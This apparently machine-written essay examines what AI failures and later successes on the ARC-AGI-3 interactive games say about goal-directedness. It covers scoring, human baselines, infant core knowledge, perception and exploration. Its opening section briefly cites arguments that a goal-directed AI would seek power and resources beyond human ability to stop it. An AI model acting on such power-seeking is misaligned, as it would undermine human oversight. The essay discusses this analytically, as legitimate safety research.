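# What failures on novel interactive games reveal about goal-directedness in AI agents

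## Background: unfamiliar games, goals and power-seeking

A novel interactive game is a game that the player has never seen, and whose rules and winning condition the player must discover by acting in it. Researchers use such games to study how people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems cope with unfamiliar situations. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Mike Knoop and François Chollet founded, released it on 25 March 2026. It is the third in a series of tests of general intelligence, and the first two used still puzzles. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports the first results: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." "Frontier" here means the most capable models at the time, which came from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

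One might take the launch scores as reassuring about AI safety, at least for now. According to a family of arguments, a capable AI system with goals would gather resources and influence, since these help with almost any goal, and people might then be unable to stop it. The system in these arguments keeps pursuing its goals as its circumstances change. On this view, a system that cannot explore an unfamiliar world or find out what to aim for there is not yet that kind of agent.

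In July 2026, *Tycho* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100 on the public games, running in a purpose-built harness (the software around a model that passes it observations, keeps its history and executes its actions). By November, a model had scored 100% in one test setup. Anyone who took the zero scores in March as evidence against dangerous agency should therefore also explain these later successes. But it would be odd to conclude from them that the models had started seeking power over one summer. Interpreting both results requires some care with terms.

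### Goals, abilities and power

*Goal-directedness* is the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A man who has lost his keys shows a good deal of it if he searches every room of his flat, then the car, and then rings the café where he had lunch. Someone who is good at searching but gives up after glancing at the hall table shows little.

*Capability* is what a system can do when it makes full use of its abilities. A trained swimmer who can cover a kilometre keeps that capability on days she doesn't swim. Performance depends on both capability and goal-directedness, so a system may perform poorly because it can't do better or because it didn't try very hard. A game score alone doesn't separate capability from goal-directedness, but researchers have proposed a formal measure that does.

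An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, as when someone learns to drive in order to take a job out of town. *Power-seeking* is acquiring or keeping resources, options or influence because they help with further goals. A shopkeeper who leases the space next door before deciding what to sell there is seeking power in this sense, but harmlessly. In arguments about AI, power-seeking becomes dangerous only under further conditions, including conditions on the system's goals and capabilities.

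None of these definitions mentions unfamiliar environments, but to achieve a goal in one, an agent must learn what its actions do there and what would count as success. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether agents can learn both, so its results are relevant to goal-directedness.

### What the player meets

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and each cell has one of 16 colours. The games are turn-based, so nothing happens on the grid until the player acts, although an action can set off a short animation. ARC Prize lists the controls as four direction keys, one key whose effect varies from game to game (it may rotate an object or pick it up), a click on any cell, an undo and a reset. Each game uses some of these and shows the player which ones. Clicking adds many possible actions, because the grid has 4,096 cells and the game does not show which of them respond.

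Each game has at least six levels, and a player has to finish one to reach the next. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that describes the design, calls the first level a tutorial. It is deliberately easy and introduces the basic interaction without explanation. Later levels add mechanics and combine them with the earlier ones. The designers kept out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and colour conventions such as green for "go". They also label each game with a four-character code and withhold its informal name from the public, since the name might give away what the player has to do.

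They also wanted each game to differ from the others. If one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games probably had too much in common. To guard against luck, they ran random players for up to a million steps and accepted a level only if random play solved it no more than once in 10,000 tries. This limit could be looser for tutorial levels.

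The collection has 135 games. ARC Prize published 25 as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and the other 55 for a prize competition. The private games are harder for both people and machines, and their mechanics overlap little with the public games'. ARC Prize therefore does not list public-set results, such as *Tycho*'s score of 100, on its official leaderboard.

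A model playing ARC-AGI-3 receives a prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest of the prompt covers how to format its replies. People in ARC Prize's tests got the same prompt. Players of a 2025 trial version, *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Game*, read on the start screen that they would need to play "to discover controls, rules, and goal".

That prompt gives the player a goal, which is to win, but the player doesn't know what counts as winning. Descriptions of the benchmark often leave out the prompt and say, correctly, that nobody tells the player the objective of a game. Working out that objective from evidence is *goal inference*, as when someone tries to win an unfamiliar card game. Setting oneself an objective that nobody supplied is *goal generation*, as when someone decides, unprompted, to start a business. An agent could be excellent at goal inference without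 ever generating a goal of its own.

### A first encounter with ls20

In the public game ls20, for example, a new player sees a map, a small shape that moves when they press a direction key, a few odd tiles on the floor, a spot with a figure on it, and another figure in the lower left corner of the screen. A bar shows how many moves remain. The player gets no explanation of how these elements are related.

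The figure in the corner is a key. The marked spot is the goal, and the player can enter it only if the key matches the goal's figure in shape, colour and orientation. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a study that replayed recorded games on ls20's own code, counts six shapes, four colours and four orientations, so the key can take 96 forms. Walking over one tile turns the key, and walking over others changes its colour or shape.

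The first level requires only one turn of the figure in the corner. A player who happens to cross the turning tile sees this figure rotate. If they also notice that it now looks like the figure at the goal, they understand the basic idea of the game and only have to walk a short way to finish. The designers calculate that a player pressing keys at random has a probability of exactly 1 in 355 of winning this level, counting all three lives. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the later levels of the preview version. The second adds pellets that restore the supply of moves, the third makes colour matter, and the eighth and last shows only part of the map. The current version has seven levels, and each of those also adds something.

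*Guessing Without Momentum* replayed the games of seven people, all of whom stepped on the colour tile before the turning tile. In three of the four model plays, the model first walked to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life. On the first level, where one turn is enough, models turned the key five times in one play and nine in another, because they thought the level would end when the key matched the goal. They had noticed that the match mattered, which is most of the puzzle, but they treated an instrumental goal as the final one. Four plays of one game can only illustrate this mistake, but a score alone would not reveal it.

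The designers list four abilities that such games are meant to test, and ls20 requires all of them. *Exploration* is getting information by acting, such as stepping on a strange tile to see what it does. *Modelling* is using what the player has seen to predict what will happen next, such as that this tile will turn the key a quarter turn every time. *Goal-setting* is identifying desirable future states without instructions, here a matching key and then the marked spot. *Planning and execution* covers choosing a route, managing the limited moves, and changing the plan when something unexpected happens. ARC Prize's earlier *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) listed memory as a separate ability, and under "goal acquisition" it included setting intermediate goals while the ultimate one is unknown. That wording fits ls20 better than the 2026 paper's phrase "intrinsic drive", since the prompt has already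 supplied the drive.

### How the score works

ARC Prize scores agents by Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), which compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number that first-time human players took. Only moves that affect the game count, so a model can reason for an hour or run programs on the side without lowering its score. The designers chose this measure partly because it penalises blind trial and error.

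Let $h_\ell$ be the human baseline for level $\ell$ and $a_\ell$ the agent's action count. A level that the agent completes scores

$$S_\ell=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2\right)$$

and a level that it does not complete scores zero. The game score is an average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on, because the early levels are easy and sometimes fall to luck. For an agent that has finished the first $k$ of $n$ levels,

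$$G=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell},\ \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\ell\,S_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell}\right).$$

The first term caps an agent's score on each game at the weighted share of levels it has finished. The benchmark score is the mean over all games.

This example uses a game with five levels, one fewer than the real minimum, to keep the arithmetic short. The human baselines are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. An agent completes the first three levels in 10, 40 and 60 actions and does not complete the fourth.

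| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | not finished | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | not reached | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 2.25 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 15%. It finished three of the five levels, one at human pace and two at half that pace. Without squaring, it would have scored 23%. If it had matched the human count on all three levels, it would have scored 40%, the maximum for finishing three levels.

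The cap of 1.15 applies after squaring, so a level's score is $\min(1.15,\ (h/a)^2)$. The paper's formula, $\min(1.0,\ h/a)^2$, puts the cap inside the square. This made no difference while the cap was 1, but since ARC Prize raised it to 1.15, a cap inside the square would let a level score as much as 1.32. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* describes a cap at "1.15x human baseline", which could refer to the ratio of actions, but it also states that a level can receive at most 1.15. ARC Prize (2026), in the release notes of its software toolkit, likewise describes a rise in the level score cap from 100% to 115%. Two papers about agents for these games, *VISTA* (2026) and *OPINE-World* (2026), write the formula with the cap outside the square, and *OPINE-World* identifies this as the code behind the official scorecards. In the example, an agent that completed level 1 in five actions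 would raise its game score from 15% to 16%, or to 17% if the cap were inside the square.

ARC Prize also stops an agent on any level once it has used five times the human number of actions, because a full evaluation of a frontier model could cost tens of thousands of dollars in early 2026. If people need 10 actions, the agent gets 50. The foundation concedes that this may lower scores somewhat. The effect on the level itself is small, because an agent that needed more than five times the human count would have scored less than 4% on it anyway. The effect on later levels is larger, because levels open in order and an agent that stalls on level 2 never reaches level 3, where it might have done well. The cutoff also prevents the evaluation from showing whether the agent would have kept trying and eventually succeeded, which matters for judging goal-directedness.

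RHAE is also limited because it is a single number. ARC Prize distinguishes the actions a player takes to explore from those it takes to carry out a strategy, but RHAE adds the two together. An agent that understands a game immediately but then plays it badly can score the same as one that takes a long time to understand the game and then plays perfectly.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions. Participants received $115 to $140 for attending, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game but could restart the current level. Staff suggested moving on after 20 minutes on a game and ended the attempt after 30. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts, with a median attempt length of 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize's separate report on the public data, *Measuring Human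 Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, gives 458 participants and does not explain the difference.

Ten people tried each candidate game, and the designers considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them independently finished every level. Saying that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore means that at least two people solved each game the first time they saw it. It does not imply that everyone, or even any one person, can solve every game.

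The public data show the gap. All ten players of the game r11l finished it, but only six of 13 finished ls20 and two of 14 finished bp35. Across the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, the foundation's table adds up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. People who don't finish a game often get far. In bp35, at least eight of the twelve who failed to finish completed six or more of the nine levels.

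The scoring scale also sets human performance at 100%, because the baseline is a human action count and an agent that matches it on every level scores 100%. The foundation sets the baseline separately for each level, using only people who completed that level, so baselines for different levels may come from different players. An individual person can score much lower. Two of the ls20 players stopped after five of the seven levels, and under the ceiling rule neither could have scored more than 54% on that game.

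A forum commenter, momom2, makes this objection, comparing the contrast between 100% and under 1% to p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it yields the wanted result). From the published graphs, momom2 estimates that an average person would score between 40% and 80%. The estimate is rough, but the commenter is right that 100% is not an average person's score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference on the older benchmark ARC-AGI-2, where panels of people solve all the tasks but the average individual scores 60%. Even so, a human average of 40% would be more than 40 times the AI scores at launch, which were below 1%.

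The median unsuccessful human attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, well short of the time limit. Many of those people presumably gave up or preferred to try for $5 elsewhere, and ARC Prize discarded sessions in which participants rushed through games with little effort. Abandoning a game doesn't show that a person lacks goals or is incapable of solving it, and the same caution applies to a model that fails.

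### The launch scores

At release, ARC Prize tested four models on the 55 semi-private games, without tools or a special harness. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and xAI's Grok-4.20 scored 0.00%.

If ARC Prize counts the cutoff from the same baseline as the score, every completed level earns at least 4%, so an agent that completed the entire benchmark at the slowest permitted pace would score 4%. All four scored far below that, so they must have left more than nine tenths of the weighted levels unfinished. Slowness alone therefore cannot explain their low scores.

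Very different agents can get the same low score. Suppose that all 55 games had six levels. An agent that finished the opening level of three games at human pace, and nothing else, would score 0.26%. So would an agent that finished the opening level of all 55 games but took a little over four times as many actions as people do. The first agent fails at nearly every game, while the second learns the basics of each one before it stalls. momom2 complains that the squaring in RHAE makes it informative mainly near human level, and the complaint is justified for scores this low.

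Sources give different numbers for the same period. Some differences are trivial, such as the launch announcement quoting 0.26% for "frontier AI" when the best of the four models had scored 0.37%. Others are larger. Before the launch, Vahdati and colleagues put AI performance on ARC-AGI-3 at 13%, a figure from a 2025 competition on preview games. The winner was a small network built for that competition, and its score predates the squared level scores and level weights that ARC Prize introduced in March 2026.

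The most confusing difference arose on 14 April, three weeks after launch, when ARC Prize redefined the human baseline, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline for a level had been the second-lowest action count among the human players. It became the upper median among those who completed the level, which is the third-lowest count when four people finish. If four people finish a level in 12, 15, 24 and 30 actions, an agent that takes 48 scores 10% under the old rule and 25% under the new one.

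ARC Prize gave two reasons for changing the rules. First, in at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing where it would lead, and that choice could make the lowest action count impossible to achieve. A baseline near the best human run therefore rewarded luck. Second, a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on nearly every level could still score below 100% because of one weak level, so ARC Prize raised the cap to 1.15 on the same day.

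The foundation called the overall effect marginal, about half a percentage point for people and AI alike. That is small compared with a score of 100% but nearly double a score of 0.26%, so an early result and a later one can differ by a large factor with no change in the model. ARC Prize also issued new versions of 15 public games that day. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), which presents a team of model-driven agents for these games, does not compare its score with preview-era results on game versions that predate the update.

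## What players know before they start

A new player of ls20 presses a key, sees a small shape move, and assumes it is a single object they control. The screen shows only some coloured cells changing. The player infers the rest from *priors*, the expectations they had before the game began. If people bring useful priors to these games and AI models lack them, the performance gap between them at launch may reflect what each already knew.

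### Core knowledge

Some of these expectations appear in the first months of life. Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, attributes them to *core knowledge*, a small set of early-developing mental systems that each deal with one kind of thing. *Core knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007) proposed four systems, for objects, actions, number and space, and a possible fifth for social partners. Spelke's book *What Babies Know* (2022) lists six: objects, places, number, geometrical forms, agents and social beings. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2023) describes the systems as automatic and unconscious, and places them between perception and explicit belief.

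Core knowledge is narrow. According to Spelke (2013), young infants expect objects to persist and to move when something touches them, but have no consistent expectations about shadows or piles of sand.

Babies can't report what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look at events. They show a baby the same event repeatedly until the baby loses interest, then show new events and time the baby's gaze. If the baby looks longer at one of the new events, the researchers infer that the baby found it more novel or surprising. They also need to check that babies who haven't seen the first event don't also prefer that new event.

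Philip Kellman and Spelke used this method in *Perception of partly occluded objects in infancy* (1983). They showed four-month-olds a rod moving from side to side behind a block, with only its two ends visible. Once the babies had lost interest, the experimenters took the block away and showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. Both displays matched what the babies had seen, but the babies looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests they had taken the ends for parts of one object. They showed no such preference when the rod had stayed still behind the block, so they seem to have relied on the ends moving together. A player who sees nine cells shift to the right together and concludes that they form one object is making much the same inference.

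Spelke (1994) sets out a strict test of knowledge, which requires a creature to use what it knows to infer things it cannot perceive. The experiment also meets this test, since the babies never saw the middle of the moving rod.

### Learned early or built in?

Four-month-olds have already had time to learn, and empiricists suspect that babies learn much of what Spelke calls core knowledge. In *Newborn and older infants' perception of partly occluded objects*, Alan Slater and colleagues (1990) tried the rod experiment on newborns and got the opposite result. The newborns looked longer at the whole rod, as if they had previously seen two separate pieces. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) argue more generally, in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, that Spelke assumes core knowledge is an innate product of evolution and so fails to explain how it develops in a child. *Training Object Permanence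 in World Models* (2026) describes an older rival account by Jean Piaget, who thought that children gradually learn through action that hidden objects still exist.

Recent AI research gives the empiricists some support. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 868 hours of video recorded from young children's point of view. The network received one frame and a tenth of a slightly later one, and had to predict the rest of the later frame. To find an object, the researchers shifted one small patch and checked what else the network predicted would move with it, the same principle as in the rod experiment. The network scored close to 100% on most tests of whether objects hold together, support each other and pass on a push. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most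 tasks.

So a general learning procedure can acquire a good deal of object knowledge from what a child sees, but this doesn't show that babies acquire it that way. The children in the recordings were about five months to five years old, all older than the babies in the rod experiment. The tests also left out object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist.

Nativists can reply with evidence from animals. In *Perception of partly occluded objects by young chicks* (1995), Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara raised newly hatched chicks with a partly hidden triangle. The chicks later preferred a whole triangle to a fragmented one, despite having had very little visual experience. Nativists can also say that an ability absent at birth may mature without being learned, as teeth do. They disagree about how much is innate. In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism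 Debate* (2024), Margolis and Laurence agree with Spelke on innate concepts but consider six systems too restrictive.

Adults have these expectations whichever side is right, so the dispute matters little for comparing adults with AI models. It is relevant to whether a model could learn these expectations from data, and the result from Aw and colleagues suggests that a model could learn at least some of them.

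### One game, redrawn

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such expectations help players by changing how a game looked while keeping its layout and rules. The game had platforms, ladders, spikes and a hostile pink creature, and the player had to fetch a key and then reach a door. For each version, the researchers recruited 120 people online and told them to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but didn't tell them what finishing involved. Players had up to 30 minutes and earned $1 if they succeeded.

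In one version, plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures, which removed their meaning (the paper calls this *semantics*). Another hid those blocks among many decoys, so players could not tell where the objects were. A third filled the empty space with textures like those of the platforms and ladders. This hid the *affordances*, the actions an object allows, such as standing on it or climbing it. A fourth gave every platform and ladder a different look, so players could not apply what they learned about one to the next.

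| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Meaning hidden | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Affordances hidden | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Meaning reversed (coins and ice cream kill) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Affordances and similarity hidden | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Meaning and objects hidden | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
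| All four hidden | 20 | 40 | about nine times the original |

The researchers also turned the game on its side in one version, so that things fell sideways, and reversed the arrow keys in another. Each change raised the average time to about three minutes.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that general priors, such as "distinct things are worth visiting", matter more than specific ones, such as "keys open doors". The figures support this less strongly than the table suggests, because two of the versions hide two things at once. Hiding meaning added 2.5 minutes to the original game, and hiding the objects as well added another 3.4. Hiding affordances added 2.9 minutes, and hiding similarity as well added another 2.9, so the four increases are similar in size. The last row stands out more, because hiding everything together added about 18 minutes, while the four separate increases add up to 11.7.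 People who lose one kind of cue seem to rely on the others, which they can't do when every kind is hidden.

People also used the pictures to work out what to aim for. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did when plain blocks replaced the pictures.

For comparison, the researchers ran a reinforcement learner, a program that starts with no knowledge of the world and learns by trial and error from reward. The full game was too large for it, so they used a smaller one. Forty people finished the small game in about 3,000 key presses, and another forty needed 6,500 when new textures hid its meaning and affordances. The program took about four million actions in both versions. Other versions that hid meaning, objects or affordances also made no significant difference to the program, but hiding similarity nearly doubled the number of actions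 it needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the design of its neural network, which treats similar-looking patches alike. The program therefore did have one prior, built in by its designers.

This comparison helps rule out that the redrawn games were simply more complicated visually. It is imperfect because the people in the main experiment played a larger game and the program's averages include only successful runs, but it is hard to see how either difference could produce the pattern.

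Priors can also mislead players. In another small game, 30 people assumed that a princess was the goal, went straight to her, and ended the game without finding rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Do the games need only core knowledge?

*ARC-AGI-3* limits its games to what it calls core knowledge priors: objects that persist and collide, basic geometry and topology, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and agents that pursue goals (infants already expect this of other people). Together with the ban on recognisable pictures, this puts players roughly in the position of those who played Dubey and colleagues' game with plain blocks. They can't recognise what specific objects mean, but objects still look like objects, and similar things usually behave alike. Players can therefore use much more of their prior knowledge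 than in the version that took 20 minutes.

The rule restricts only what designers put into the games, so adult players can still draw on much that they already know. Dubey and colleagues mention, but did not study, the expectations that games have goals and that moving up and to the right usually means progress. An experienced player also expects levels to build on one another and a shrinking bar to represent some kind of limit. ARC Prize didn't choose its participants for special skills, but they could easily have played video games for years.

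In ls20, walking over a tile rotates a figure in a distant corner of the screen. On Spelke's account, infants expect objects to move only on contact, so core knowledge of objects would count against this connection. People who have used a light switch or played games with a status display in the corner will find it much easier to believe. A player who isn't looking for the connection could still discover it by noticing that the two events always happen together, but that takes longer, and the benchmark's score depends on the number of actions.

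The claim is therefore plausible if it means that the games don't require any particular fact from school or culture, but it is probably false as a description of how people solve them so quickly. To test it, researchers would have to compare experienced and inexperienced video game players, or include people who have never played a video game.

Language models, like people, start with knowledge of video games. They have read a vast amount about them, and they learn from their prompt that they are playing a game. They may well know from reading that a shrinking bar represents a limit, but they might have been unable to see that there was a bar. Their knowledge can even hurt them when they mistake a new game for a familiar one.

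### Did the models fail to see the games?

In 2024 and early 2025, models that accept images had clear gaps in the kind of knowledge that Spelke studies. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 230 of these models on 1,503 questions about twelve abilities that develop in childhood. On object permanence, where a typical task is to identify which cup hides a ball after the cups are shuffled, people scored 88%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 53% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 32%. But GPT-4o matched people at telling where one object ends and another begins, and beat them on questions about using tools.

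The researchers also altered 45 of the questions so that the picture looked similar but the right answer was reversed. People did about equally well on both versions, but almost none of the models did, though all of these models are now long out of date. Some fell below chance on the altered pictures, which suggests that they had been answering from familiar patterns. But explaining the relevant concept in the prompt raised average accuracy by more than 6%, so some models had knowledge they weren't using.

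The best current models do far better, but their remaining mistakes on simple questions are mostly visual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, and the best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Of all the wrong answers, 73% came from errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or path (31%) or miscounting (23%). Extra reasoning helped little with vision. Cutting the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reduced its reliability score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on visual ones.

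The rate of perceptual failure was much lower than 73%. If all the perceptual errors came from questions with images, they spoiled about 12% of the answers to those questions, and weaker models account for many of these errors. The researchers had also kept only questions that some model had got wrong, and more than half of these had images. An AI judge assigned the causes, although a second judge agreed with it in 84% of cases. Each question allowed only one reply, whereas a player who misreads the screen in a game can act, see that something is wrong and look again.

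Other benchmarks from late 2026 also show this weakness, but their results differ on how far it extends. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 62% of counting items in all three runs, though this result doesn't include the newer GPT-6 Astra, which was added later. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of failures on intuitive visual puzzles to perception, 41% to inferring things that the picture doesn't show, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. But in *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 94% on spatial judgements, such as which of two things is closer, while people scored 87%, though the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions.

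Researchers can find the cause of a model's errors more reliably by correcting what it sees and checking whether it still fails than by labelling the errors afterwards. *Lost in Perception* (2026) did this for physics and geometry problems by supplying verified descriptions of the pictures. The models, which were not frontier models, then solved a substantial fraction of the problems they had failed, but not all of them, so both perception and reasoning had been at fault.

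ARC Prize similarly argues that perception was not what limited models on its games. Its main evidence is that Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one public game without a harness and 97% with one built at Duke University, using the same programming interface both times. The model must therefore have been able to get what it needed from that game's frames, but this doesn't establish that models read every game well. On another game, bp35, the same model scored 0% with and without the harness. The harness also let the model run its own programs on past frames, so it could have used code to extract details such as the location of every red cell.

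The most direct evidence on perception comes from *VISTA*, a harness that researchers at MIT built around images. In ARC Prize's setup, models receive each frame as a grid of numbers, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 on the public games. When the MIT team gave it images instead, it scored 47. The team also used different software, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a difference this large looks like strong support for the perceptual explanation.

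A second experiment undercuts it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99 with the complete VISTA harness, which stores every past frame and lets the model retrieve frames, enlarge parts of them and read exact colours. When the researchers replaced the pictures with grids of numbers and left everything else in place, performance stayed about the same, so the model could evidently work from the numbers.

The researchers suspect that pictures helped so much in the simpler setup because they take up less space. A grid of numbers takes up about 4,000 *tokens*, the units in which a model processes its input, and a picture takes up about 308. An action can produce up to seven frames of animation, or 28,000 tokens as numbers. About six such actions would fill the 175,000 tokens that the setup allows, after which the earliest turns drop out. If so, much of what looks like poor sight was due to the model losing access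 to earlier turns.

Vision still mattered somewhat. Adding the stored frames and the ability to enlarge them raised the score from 70 to 94, though this change could have helped memory as well as vision. To separate the two, the same team used still pictures of mazes and tangled lines, which have no history to remember. The harness raised accuracy on these from 41% to 63%, compared with 92% for people. When the team rendered the ARC-AGI-3 games in three dimensions, the score fell from 99 to 84 and the model needed more than twice as many actions. These results come from the easier public games, which the models may have seen in training, and from models newer than those that failed in March. Poor perception probably lowered the March models' scores somewhat, but I would not expect better vision alone to have made them succeed.

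### What a missing representation implies

If a model failed because it could not pick out the objects on the screen, that would be a gap in capability. We still would not know whether the model was using the abilities it did have to try to win.

Players took almost random paths through the hardest version of Dubey and colleagues' game, and someone who saw only those paths might conclude that they weren't trying to get anywhere. But they earned money only if they finished, and other people recruited in the same way finished the original version in under two minutes. Many players did drop out, and the researchers raised the payment to $2.25 to encourage them to continue. The higher payment gave players more reason to persist but no information about where the ladders were.

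## How people and machines explore

A player who can't tell where the ladders are has to try things and see what happens. Everyone starts ARC-AGI-3 in a similar position, since even a player who sees the screen perfectly doesn't yet know what the keys do. The score counts every action, so what the player tries first matters.

### Reward, information and influence

People try an action because they expect it to be rewarding, because they expect to learn from it, or because it will let them do more afterwards. Someone who has just moved to a town may go back to a café they liked, try one they know nothing about, or buy a bicycle to reach more places.

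An action's *expected reward* is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. It gives little guidance at the start of an ARC-AGI-3 game, where the main sign of success is that a level ends. Until the player has some idea of how to end a level, all actions have roughly the same expected reward.

*Expected information gain* is the amount by which an action should reduce the player's uncertainty. Researchers measure uncertainty as entropy, often in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a player gives each possible rule $h$ the probability $b(h)$, the entropy of these beliefs is

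$$H(b)=-\sum_h b(h)\log_2 b(h)$$

and the expected information gain of an action $a$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}(a)=H(b)-\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[H(b\mid a,o)\big],$$

where $o$ is what the player observes after acting. The expected gain is never negative, although a single surprising observation can leave a player less certain than before.

*Empowerment* measures how much influence an agent's actions have over its future states. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, give the usual definition for a state $s$:

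$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)}\sum_{a,s'}p(a)\,p(s'\mid a,s)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid a,s)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(s'\mid a',s)}$$

Here $p(s'\mid a,s)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $p(a)$ is how often the agent chooses $a$. The sum is the number of bits an onlooker would learn about the agent's action by seeing only the next state. The formula takes the largest value this sum can have, so it measures how much the agent could influence what happens next, whether or not it does. If every action has a fixed result, empowerment is $\log_2$ of the number of different states the agent can reach in one move.

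A player stands in a hall with two doors. One opens onto a closet with no other exit, and the other onto a landing with doors to three more rooms. Each move takes the player through one door. From the closet the player can only return to the hall, so empowerment there is $\log_2 1=0$ bits. The hall has two possible destinations, which gives 1 bit, and the landing has four (the three rooms and the hall), which gives 2 bits. A player who knows the layout and wants influence will therefore go to the landing.

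Now suppose the player doesn't know which door is which and considers both arrangements equally likely. Opening either door would resolve this 1 bit of uncertainty, so both doors have an information gain of 1 bit. They also offer equal influence, an average of 1 bit, because each is equally likely to lead to the closet or the landing. Once the player has looked behind one door, there is nothing more to learn about the layout, and the landing offers more influence.

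These motives can conflict. If the player learns that the closet contains £10 and the other rooms are empty, the closet offers the highest expected reward but gives the player no influence.

The motives differ further when outcomes are random. Suppose the landing has a revolving floor that sends the player to one of the four places at random, whichever door they pick. Empowerment on the landing is then zero, because the player's choice makes no difference. Information gain is also zero once the player knows how the floor works. But the result of each trip is still unpredictable, so an agent that seeks out whatever it can't predict might ride the floor forever. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) calls this the "noisy TV problem", in which random stimuli distract curious agents although they offer nothing to master. Agents that seek influence have a different weakness. They often take their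 model of the world as fixed, but in the example, an agent can't head for the landing until it has learned which door leads there.

### Children at play

Young children are sensitive to how much they could learn from a toy. In *Serious Fun* (2007), Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz showed preschoolers a box with two levers. For some children, both levers went down together and two toys popped up, so the child couldn't tell which lever did what. Other children saw the effect of each lever separately. Each child could then play with that box or an unfamiliar one. Children who had seen the levers move together spent more time with the old box, while those who knew how it worked preferred the new one.

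Babies also investigate objects that break their expectations. In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (2015), Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a toy that seemed to pass through a solid wall, or one that seemed to float after leaving a shelf. When the babies were then given the toy, those who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it. Banging is a sensible test of whether the toy is solid, and dropping is a sensible test of whether it needs support. The results also show a use for the core knowledge that Spelke describes, since a baby with no expectations about walls would have had no reason to test the toy.

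Comparing children with machines is harder, because they rarely face the same task. In *Exploring Exploration* (2020), Eliza Kosoy and colleagues had young children explore mazes in DeepMind Lab, a virtual environment built for training AI agents. The children searched systematically, much like depth-first search, a standard computer procedure that follows a path to its end and then goes back to the last untried turning. Their choices matched this procedure about 90% of the time when they explored freely and 96% when they were looking for something.

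Lidayan and colleagues, including Kosoy, later compared children, adults and learning programs in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials and make tools. People played for up to 20 minutes, with no stated objective or visible score. The programs trained for a million steps. One was rewarded for reaching varied states, another for encountering new things, and a third for the game's own achievements, such as making a tool. Adults explored better on every measure than the programs rewarded for variety or novelty. The program rewarded for achievements matched adults on the average number of achievements per episode, which suggests that the other programs did worse partly because they lacked a good reason to prefer one discovery over another.

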